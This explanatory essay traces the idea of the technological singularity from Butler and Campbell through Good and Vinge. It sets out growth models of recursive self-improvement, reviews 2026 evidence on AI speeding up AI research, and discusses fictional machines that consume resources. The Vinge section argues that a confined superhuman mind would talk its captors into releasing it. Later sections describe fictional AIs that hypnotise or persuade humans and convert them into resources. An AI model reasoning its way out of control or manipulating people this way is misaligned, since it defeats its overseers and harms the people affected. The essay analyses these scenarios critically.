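# The technological singularity in science fiction: self-improving machines and their supposed appetite for resources

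## Where the story of the singularity came from

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines more intelligent than humans make the future impossible for humans to predict. Science fiction writers and mathematicians developed the idea together, and its best-known advocate, Vernor Vinge, was both. In the usual story, people build a machine about as intelligent as themselves. It redesigns itself, the improved version does the same faster, and within years (in some tellings, hours) it is far more intelligent than its makers. It then begins to consume vast amounts of energy and matter, and humans are an obstacle to this.

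The story joins three claims: that machines can improve themselves without human help, that the resulting machine wants ever more resources, and that this brings it into conflict with people. Each can be true without the next. A machine might redesign itself until it was better than any living mathematician, then keep proving theorems on the hardware it already had. Another might gather enormous resources that nobody else had a use for, such as sunlight in empty space, and harm no one. Conflict over resources doesn't require self-improvement either, since people with ordinary machines have long fought over land and fuel. Early versions of the story rarely contain all three claims.

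### Butler and Campbell

The story starts with Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. Butler applied the new theory of evolution to tools. He treated the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley as the most primitive forms of mechanical life, and warned that "the machines are gaining ground upon us". TechSpot, a technology news site, suggests that the letter may contain the first published argument for halting technological progress to keep machines from dominating people. Butler developed the same ideas in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in the chapters called "The Book of the Machines".

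Butler imagined machines coming to dominate people without runaway self-improvement. People improve the machines year after year and lose power to them as a result. He expected the machines to treat their human servants tolerably well, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Their appetite for resources is no more than a steam engine's need for someone to shovel the coal.

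Self-designing machines appeared in magazine fiction in the twentieth century. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a book chapter on early twentieth-century futurology, places S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), a warning about where machine evolution might lead, just before *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), the most relevant story here. Campbell's story is set in 2538, when humanity has dwindled from nearly ten billion to two million and lives on the work of thinking machines. Invaders from another star arrive with beams that kill every living thing they touch but leave the machines unharmed, so the machines have to do the fighting.

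The result is an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which machines design better machines faster and faster, though Campbell did not have that term. The machines pool all of science in one new brain, F-1, and finish it in a day. F-1 builds a smaller and better machine, F-2, and burns out its own generators in the effort. F-2, which draws its power from annihilating matter, decides that F-1 is not worth repairing, dissolves it in seconds, and makes another machine to take command. But F-1 gets its start from a human scientist, Roal, whose half-formed guess about the hydrogen atom goes beyond anything its own logic can reach. In the later story of the singularity, machines would not need human help at this point.

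The machines never turn on people. They defend them to the end but fail, and in a late scene Roal and his colleague Trest are the only two humans left in the Solar System. According to the blog Variety SF (2009), the machines eventually outgrow the invaders, drive them off and inherit the Earth. Campbell attributes greed for territory to the living invaders. His narrator, itself an outdated machine, struggles to believe that they would destroy "merely that they might possess", when sharing would have been easier. Roal explains that an invading life-form naturally seizes planets. The machines lack this impulse because people designed them to cooperate.

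### Von Neumann and Good

The word "singularity" came from mathematics, where it means a point at which a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results (SF Encyclopedia, *Singularity*). In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. The trend, he wrote, seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

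This single sentence from Ulam is limited evidence of what von Neumann thought. Ulam was describing, in his own words, a conversation he did not date, and he did not make clear which of them chose the mathematical term. The sentence is about the pace of technology in general and does not mention thinking machines, so a reader could accept it and still believe that no computer will ever think.

The self-improving machine in this story comes from "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Vinge (1993) quotes its central passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people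 can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that beats everyone at everything, so it must also beat everyone at designing machines. But the definition does not determine how large the next improvement would be or how long it would take. Each machine could design a slightly better one while the gains shrank towards nothing, so the mathematics of self-improvement needs separate treatment. The argument also starts from an ultraintelligent machine that already exists, and does not cover how people would build it.

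Good left the question of conflict open. He said the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The passage does not mention an appetite for resources. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### Vinge's singularity

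Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the effects of Good's machine. By his own account he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and he put the idea into print in a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the key passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Von Neumann had also expected a future that nobody could foresee, but Vinge thought the underlying cause was that technology would create something smarter than human beings. Without that, he later wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly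 absorbed.

Vinge presented the long version ten years later, at a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the event, and the original text is in its proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that wakes up together with its users, an interface so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. A self-improving machine is only one of the four, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely the easier route.

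His case for a runaway rests on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems through the survival and death of creatures, while people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests much faster still would surpass us roughly as much as we surpass the lower animals. It would presumably use that speed to create more intelligent minds even more quickly. The analogy gives some support to the claim that progress could become very fast, but it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating, because many experiments have to be done in the physical world.

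Vinge was more pessimistic than Good about control. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or ...". He thought that confining it would not work for long, and asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and over a few such years the prisoner could surely find some "helpful advice" that also led to their release. Building rules into the machine would make it weaker than a rival's unrestricted one, he argued, so competition would favour the rival. For the same reason, he thought no government could stop the process, since a law against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

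Vinge's version therefore includes conflict, and he counted human extinction among the possible outcomes, but he gave no argument that a superhuman mind would want more energy or matter than it had. His fear came from the way people treat animals, and from the thought that stronger minds might keep human-level ones as components for dull work. Near the end of the slightly later version of the paper, which circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he suggested that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than an amplified human one because humans evolved to regard competition as deadly, a view Campbell's narrator would have shared.

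Vinge is a difficult source to cite for the claim that self-improving machines would consume resources endlessly. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University has on file, he said that he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable" beyond that point. If that is strictly true, nobody can know whether the machines would behave this way. A forecast of endless consumption needs some argument about how minds with goals behave, and any such argument implies that we can know something about what happens after the singularity. The SF Encyclopedia entry records a different doubt from some writers, who hold that earlier cultures could not have predicted our networked, data-saturated present, so some version of the singularity has already happened. If they are right, unpredictability is a poor test for superhuman minds.

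The paper's most quoted sentence is its forecast: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge added that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He then gave a wider margin, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ran out in March 2023. By then nobody had built a machine that outdid people in nearly every field, and the human era had not ended. The forecast is very hard to check if it is read as promising only the means of creating such a mind, as a defender could argue, and Vinge's own margin refers to the event itself.

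That wider margin has not yet passed as of October 2026, and some heads of AI companies already apply Vinge's term to the present. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, but he described a continuing exponential curve with no single tipping point. Vinge meant something more abrupt, a runaway that might surprise even the researchers involved.

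Vinge granted that there might never be a singularity if single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume. A minority of participants at a 1992 workshop he cites suspected that they do, in which case the hardware of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years.

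### Writing a mind greater than the writer's

Vinge saw the singularity as a problem for writers as well as a forecast. An author can call a character a genius and spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second. But a mind that was qualitatively better than the author's, and not just faster, would have thoughts that the author could not have or write down. Vinge illustrated the difference by doubting that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. In the *Omni* piece he said that the problem already haunted a number of science fiction writers, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. By 1993 he was describing "an opaque wall across the future".

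Writers have found several ways to depict minds that people cannot understand, and the SF Encyclopedia entry gives examples of each. The most common is to tell the story through a character whom the change has left behind. In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) and Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* (1959, expanded 1966), characters of low intelligence help to make the change visible. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1983, expanded 1985), where altered biology replaces the computer, people immune to the transformation serve the same purpose. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), minds rebuild the Solar System into an enormous computer while characters who remain recognisably human look on from outside. Campbell had already used the device in 1932, with a narrator who is the last of a superseded type of machine. Because such witnesses can see what a mind builds and uses up but cannot follow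 its thoughts, the reader learns much more about its size than about its reasons.

Other novels skip over the singularity itself. In Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend the crucial period in stasis, a kind of suspended time, and come out to find the rest of humanity gone. The novel implies that a singularity was the cause, but no character saw it happen. Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) sets the event well before the story opens.

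In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), galactic society has banned artificial intelligence after a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad, a name that alludes to Samuel Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*. The ban lets Herbert tell a far-future story about human rulers and their schemes. It works well as a premise for a novel, though Vinge thought it implausible as a forecast, for the competitive reasons already given.

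Other stories, such as David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005) and Sue Lange's *We, Robots* (2007), show the strain as the singularity approaches and end before it arrives. All of these approaches solve a narrative problem, and a novelist's choice among them is not evidence of what real machines would do.

### The terms

Butler, Campbell and Vinge wrote about what machines would do to people without saying what it means for a machine to want something. Later arguments about resources depend on that meaning, and they use a few terms from philosophy and decision theory. In these terms, "want" describes how a system chooses and does not imply that it has feelings.

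An agent is a system that has goals and chooses actions to achieve them. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and picks a route to cover the floor is a very simple agent. A pocket calculator isn't one, because it returns its answer regardless of what happens next.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. A woman who buys a train ticket to visit her sister wants the visit for its own sake and the ticket only as a means. If her sister turns up at her door, the woman no longer needs the ticket.

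An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that scores outcomes and picks the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Suppose a delivery program gives an outcome one point for each parcel delivered. The motorway offers an 80 per cent chance of delivering ten parcels and a 20 per cent chance of hitting a jam and delivering only two, so its expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The back road guarantees eight, so the program takes the motorway. The definition doesn't specify how outcomes are scored, and a maximiser could give its top score to sitting still.

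Superintelligence means a mind that far outperforms the best people in nearly every field, including physics, law, persuasion and engineering. A chess program that beats the world champion is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A strong chess program with its scoring reversed, for example, will search just as deeply for ways to lose. The thesis does not address how likely each combination is. It counts against both the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would have to be kind and the assumption that it would have to be greedy.

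A resource is anything that expands what an agent can do, such as energy, matter, computing hardware, money or access. For the delivery program, fuel and the code that opens a customer's gate are both resources.

Compute means computing hardware and the calculations it performs. The same chess program will look further ahead with ten minutes a move on a fast processor than with one minute a move on a slow one.

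## How self-improvement could run away, and what could stop it

Good's argument left open how much each machine would improve on the one before it, and self-improvement runs away only if those gains stay large enough. In today's version of this loop, a company trains an AI model by running a vast number of calculations on data. The finished model then helps with research by writing code, running experiments and suggesting better training methods. With those methods the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, which does the next round of research better or faster.

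Better methods can greatly reduce the training an AI model needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about when the name applies. A July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, reported that some people use it for any feedback from a model to its successor. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential (exponential growth adds the same percentage every year), or for a model that builds its successor with no human help. A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be true under only some of these definitions.

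### A growth equation

A simple equation covers the main possibilities:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the system's ability, on a scale where the starting system counts as 1, and t is time in years. The left-hand side, dI/dt, is the speed at which ability rises. The constant c is that speed at the start, so with c = 0.5 a year the system begins by gaining half a unit a year. The exponent k sets how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. If k is 0, ability has no effect on the speed. If k is 1, doubling the ability doubles the speed, and if k is above 1, doubling it more than doubles the speed.

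With c = 0.5, ability grows as follows:

| k | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | about 12 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | about 148 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | no value: infinite at year 4 |

With k = 0.5, ability keeps rising, but its growth rate falls from 50 per cent a year to about 14 per cent over the decade. With k = 1, the rate stays at 50 per cent. With k = 1.5, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t/4)², which reaches infinity at year four, when the bracket shrinks to zero. For any k above 1, the formula reaches infinity after 1/(c(k − 1)) years, which is twenty years for k = 1.1 and two years for k = 2.

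After one year the three curves lie within about 15 per cent of one another, so it is hard to tell a runaway from a slow climb with only a short run of data, even if the measurements are good.

The value of k also depends on how ability is measured. Chess ratings and company revenue would give different values for the same machine, and an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The infinity depends less on the measure, since the k = 1.5 curve still reaches it at year four on that scale.

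No real system would follow that curve to the end. The equation assumes that c and k stay the same at every level of ability, but experiments take time, chips work at finite speeds, and physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy and matter can do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reserve "intelligence explosion" for a literal infinity, a much stricter sense than Good's, and focus on what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up their own progress without any increase in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. This acceleration can later stop. Even so, a run at k = 1.5 that stopped after three years would leave the system sixteen times as able as at the start.

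### Whether k is high or low

Good's argument is the simplest case for a high k. The philosopher David Chalmers added a missing step to it in *The Singularity* (2010), proposing that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine can build one that is 10 per cent more intelligent, and each successor can do the same. After fifty generations, intelligence is about 117 times the original. In this example, k is 1 if every generation takes equally long, and above 1 if smarter machines also finish sooner.

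Chalmers supported the proposal by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing's advantage in ability was modest compared with his advantage in what he could design, since he helped invent the computer. The comparison is weak evidence about a long chain of improvements. Turing worked before anyone had made the field's basic discoveries, whereas the fiftieth machine would have to improve on forty-nine earlier rounds of work.

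Thorstad (2024) argues for a low k in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He thinks the singularity hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that nobody has properly supported, and that the defences by Chalmers and by Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), do not overcome the reasons for doubt. One reason is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Another is that a process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest step.

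The history of ordinary industries supports Thorstad. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of fields from agriculture to semiconductors that estimate the counterpart of k at well below 1, which means steady progress has needed ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find a value below 1 when they leave out the help AI gives to research.

A defender of the runaway can answer that this omission matters. Better wheat doesn't make plant breeders cleverer, but a better AI model may be a better AI researcher. Cunningham and colleagues add this effect to the standard model of innovation. In their version, the number that plays the part of k is

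a + b × d

where a measures how past progress in algorithms affects the pace of further progress, b measures how much more capable AI speeds up research, and d measures how much better algorithms raise AI's capabilities. All three are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in a result when its cause rises by 1 per cent. Take some invented values: a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and d = 1.6. A historian of wheat or steel would see only the 0.3 and expect progress to slow. With AI's own contribution, 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Ideas can get harder to find and the loop can still run away, if AI's help outweighs the added difficulty.

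Bottlenecks are harder to overcome, because they make b or d fall as the loop proceeds. Suppose training a model involves two jobs that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that job's compute use by a factor of a hundred reduces the total from 100 units to 50.5, and no further work on it can bring the total below 50. Some jobs also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. The robot is useful while there is fruit on the low branches, but that is little evidence of whether the robot or the person will pick the rest.

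A bottleneck can disappear, however, if AI learns to do the work that caused it. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts, jumping where AI is useful and then stalling until AI can help with the remaining work. They also think an acceleration might stay narrow. Algorithms, mathematics and code are fairly easy to check, so AI could improve very quickly at these and much more slowly at work with no clear right answer. Such a system could speed up its own development without becoming a superintelligence.

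### Software alone, or more chips as well

The loop described so far runs on hardware that a company already has. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish it from loops in which AI designs better chips or builds more chip factories. Those loops are slower, since a company can copy new software in minutes but needs years to build a factory. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, argue that how far software could go by itself depends on the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the returns to further software research, and how far today's software is from its limits.

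More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, which trains more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle accelerate even if algorithms never improved. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, reports that the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Political resistance can interrupt the loop. Local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

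Whether software could run away without new chips turns on whether research effort can replace compute. AI researchers have ideas, but they have to test most of them by training models, and that uses chips. Imagine that a company gets a million times as much research effort, from copies of a model as good as its staff, while its compute for experiments stays the same. A standard formula in economics gives the resulting pace of research:

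F = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

E is compute for experiments and L is research effort, and both start at 1. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 0.5, they are good substitutes, and research goes about 250,000 times faster. If ρ is close to 0, it goes about 1,000 times faster. If ρ is −1, the two are complements, like a cook and an oven, and research goes only about twice as fast, even with an infinite number of brilliant researchers.

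Nobody knows the real value of ρ for AI research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued that if compute and research effort are complements, a software-driven acceleration can last only until compute runs short. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the passage, in which Epoch also said that it knew of no good estimate, but that complements are common elsewhere in the economy and this should inform expectations about AI.

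Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether compute and research effort are substitutes or complements, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggested that they are substitutes, but a second model, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, suggested that they are complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

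The formula may be unreliable at extremes. With ρ = −1, it also implies that a fixed group of researchers could never more than double their pace, however much compute they got. Someone applying it in the days of the abacus would have concluded that all later computers could at most double the speed of research. Researchers can also adapt to a shortage, for instance by designing smaller experiments that reveal more. These points count against a strict ceiling on progress, but they don't establish how far the software loop could go.

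There is some evidence that better algorithms depend on more compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic progress had been faster for the largest training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability is compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 10, better algorithms raise capability until their quality reaches 10, after which capability stays at 100 however much they improve. But progress may have been faster for large training runs simply because companies kept making the runs larger, which led researchers to find methods that suited them.

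If research effort can replace compute, a machine could improve itself enormously on the chips it already had. If it can't, continuing to improve at the same pace would require more chips, factories and electricity, whatever the machine's goal. Self-improvement would then lead to the supposed appetite for resources, but it would take a further argument to show that the machine would try to get those resources itself. Today, people decide to build the data centres.

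### AI doing AI research, up to November 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength from existing data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. On their assumptions, AI would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

They then looked at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, scored 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9 per cent per point, well below 15 per cent.

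The paper presents this as a first attempt at the calculation, with almost no direct evidence for the most important number. It describes the fourfold gain, which the engineers estimated themselves, as very likely too high. That figure also came from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. These problems mostly suggest that the true return was even lower. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and according to the paper, the return has probably been rising. The estimate is therefore some evidence against a self-sustaining loop over that period as a whole, but much weaker evidence about late 2026.

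Anthropic's engineers were each adding about eight times as many lines of code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. More code need not mean better research, however. In a test run by Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

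Willison (2026) describes a chart published by OpenAI in which its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This spending measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much they discover. If the same discoveries now take far more AI work, the return on research effort has fallen.

Outside studies have found clearer limits. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) draws lessons from four attempts to have language models do research on their own. Cunningham and colleagues report that it found a range of weaknesses, both in the models' taste in ideas and in how they carried the ideas out. Four attempts are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that AI writes most of the new code at several leading companies, but they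 know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Their paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, was published by the research organisation RAND.

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence, judging that a staff survey gave little information about the level of risk, partly because of its size and wording, and that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. For the new assessment, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

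METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it stressed how uncertain that share was.

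Anthropic had already reported smaller speed-ups in its system cards, its published documents on each model's abilities and risks. The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a figure of 1.5 or more from the September card for Claude Opus 5.5. Infobae reports 1.7 from the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

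Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, since people had given them little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company equally.

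If METR is right about the cause, AI is now speeding up AI research, and the loop is no longer only hypothetical. That does not show that k is above 1. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period, but whether the acceleration is self-sustaining depends on what would happen if such inputs stayed fixed. A single large gain in productivity could also double the pace for a while without leading to another. METR says researchers mostly use the models as assistants, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that "there are some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

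80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said that its models had not reached this threshold, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks they probably have. The threshold measures speed, though, so a company could cross it and stay at the new pace without accelerating further.

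Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) connects the report to Anthropic's plan to sell shares that month at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which gave the company a financial interest in people believing that its models were improving rapidly.

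The cuts also affect the assessment of bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months. But it had changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the assessment and said it had no confidence in the conclusion.

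## Why stories make the machine hungry

A self-improving machine could need more hardware because it is short of compute, but science fiction writers don't always give that reason when their machines consume a planet. Some fictional machines turn matter into computing power, some merely copy themselves, some live off people, and some use up everything in pursuit of one trivial goal. Other fictional superintelligences take almost nothing, and any explanation of why the rest consume so much has to account for them too.

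### Planets into computers

Computronium is imagined matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. In *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), the descendants of humanity's software turn much of the Solar System into it. According to a review on Fourmilab, the programmer John Walker's website, they use molecular nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule, to get the most computation from a given mass and the energy around it. They treat everything else as "dumb matter". By the last part of the novel, the inner planets are gone and shells of computing material surround the sun, each running on waste heat from the shell inside it.

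The minds in these shells descend partly from automated companies. They trade with one another in a system called Economics 2.0, which unaltered humans can't understand well enough to join. The remaining human characters live in a habitat floating in Saturn's upper atmosphere and must decide whether to flee. HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)* remarks that the conversion comes to seem inevitable in any solar system that undergoes a singularity. But Stross also limits the machines' appetite. His star-sized minds rarely travel, because leaving home would cut them off from the fast connections they depend on.

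Readers disagree about how bleak *Accelerando* is. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* gives a mild reading in its title, while Stross has said that behind the cheerful surface capitalism eats everything and most of humanity dies. *Accelerando II*, a blog essay, treats the novel partly as a critique of present economic trends and connects it to the Kardashev scale, a 1960s scheme that ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. A writer who borrows that scale therefore assumes that progress means using more energy.

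### Replicators

In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, the biotechnologist Vergil Ulam makes intelligent cells from his own white blood cells. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he smuggles them out of the laboratory by injecting them into himself. They rebuild his body from the inside, spread to other people, and absorb most of the living things in North America. The cells aren't hostile, and at first they don't know that a world exists outside their host. They preserve the minds of many people whose bodies they dissolve, so Bear leaves it unclear whether those people have died.

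In 1986, three years after the first version of Bear's story, the engineer K. Eric Drexler named this kind of disaster "gray goo" in *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined a microscopic machine in a bottle of chemicals that builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. The two then build two more, and so on. After ten hours, enough time for 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two, if the chemicals did not run out long before. Drexler meant this example to show the limits of exponential growth as well as its speed.

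The goo took up two paragraphs and a note in Drexler's book. *Omni* magazine brought it to a mass audience in November 1986. In 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term, because public fear of the goo was hindering research on nanotechnology that did not copy itself. In a paper that year, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories do not need machines that can replicate on their own in the wild.

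Gray goo spreads by copying itself, as mould does over bread, and needs no superintelligence or even a goal. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had already imagined something close to it in *The Invincible* (1964), where swarms of tiny machines dominate a planet after a long mechanical evolution in which simple swarms outlasted more intelligent machines. Such stories show how copying can use up a world, but they are poor evidence of what a thinking machine would want.

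### People as the resource

In the film *The Matrix* (1999), humans have blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines respond by growing people in pods, keeping their minds busy with a simulated world, and using their bodies for energy. The rebel leader Morpheus says a body produces more than 25,000 British thermal units of heat. He gives no period for this figure, but it is about three times what a person at rest gives off in a day.

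The scheme cannot work as a power source, because a body gets all its energy from food. If each sleeper receives 2,000 kilocalories a day, nearly all of it ends up as heat, at a rate of about 97 watts. The machines need a temperature difference to turn that heat into electricity. With a body at 37°C and surroundings at 20°C, thermodynamics limits them to converting at most 5.5 per cent of it, or about 5 watts. If they burned the same food in a power station with an efficiency of 40 per cent, they would get about 39 watts. They therefore lose about 34 watts for every person they feed, even before they power the pumps and the simulation.

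Crops cannot grow under the black sky in *The Matrix*. Morpheus says that the machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living, but an adult body contains roughly 125,000 kilocalories, enough to feed one sleeper for about two months. A sleeper who lived for seventy years would need about 400 bodies. Morpheus also mentions that the machines have a form of fusion, and if it works, they would have no use for human heat.

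The plot of *The Matrix* makes more sense if the machines want human brains. In Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath" (1999), written to promote the film, they use people as processors. Dan Simmons had already used the idea in *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990). In these novels, a society of artificial minds called the TechnoCore provides humanity with farcasters, doorways that connect hundreds of worlds. The second book reveals that the Core borrows the brains of farcaster users as computing hardware for its attempt to build a godlike intelligence. The human leader, Meina Gladstone, has the farcaster network destroyed to stop the Core.

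A machine that lives off people has a reason to keep them alive, much as Butler's machines did. In Simmons's novels, one faction of the Core wants to be rid of humanity and another would rather keep it. *The Matrix* and the *Hyperion* novels are therefore about captivity and parasitism more than extinction.

### One goal and everything it uses up

Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) puts the player in the position of the machine. At first, each click of a button makes one paperclip. The player buys wire, adjusts the price, and earns enough trust from the human owners to receive more processors and memory. Once the player releases a fleet of hypnotic drones, humans no longer matter, and the player turns the Earth into wire. Self-copying probes then do the same to the rest of the universe. At the end, the player can take apart the factories and computing hardware to make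 the last few clips. Nothing in the game suggests that the machine hates anyone, and the player usually doesn't either, being occupied with raising the number of paperclips.

The machine in *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), a story published online under the name Iceman, has a kinder goal. A games company builds an artificial intelligence called CelestAI to run an online world based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*, and instructs it to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI concludes that it can do this best by copying people's minds into the game. It needs their consent, so it persuades them one at a time, and most end up happy. Then it converts the Earth, and later other star systems, into hardware to run their world. It also uses alien creatures as material if they don't fit its definition of a human.

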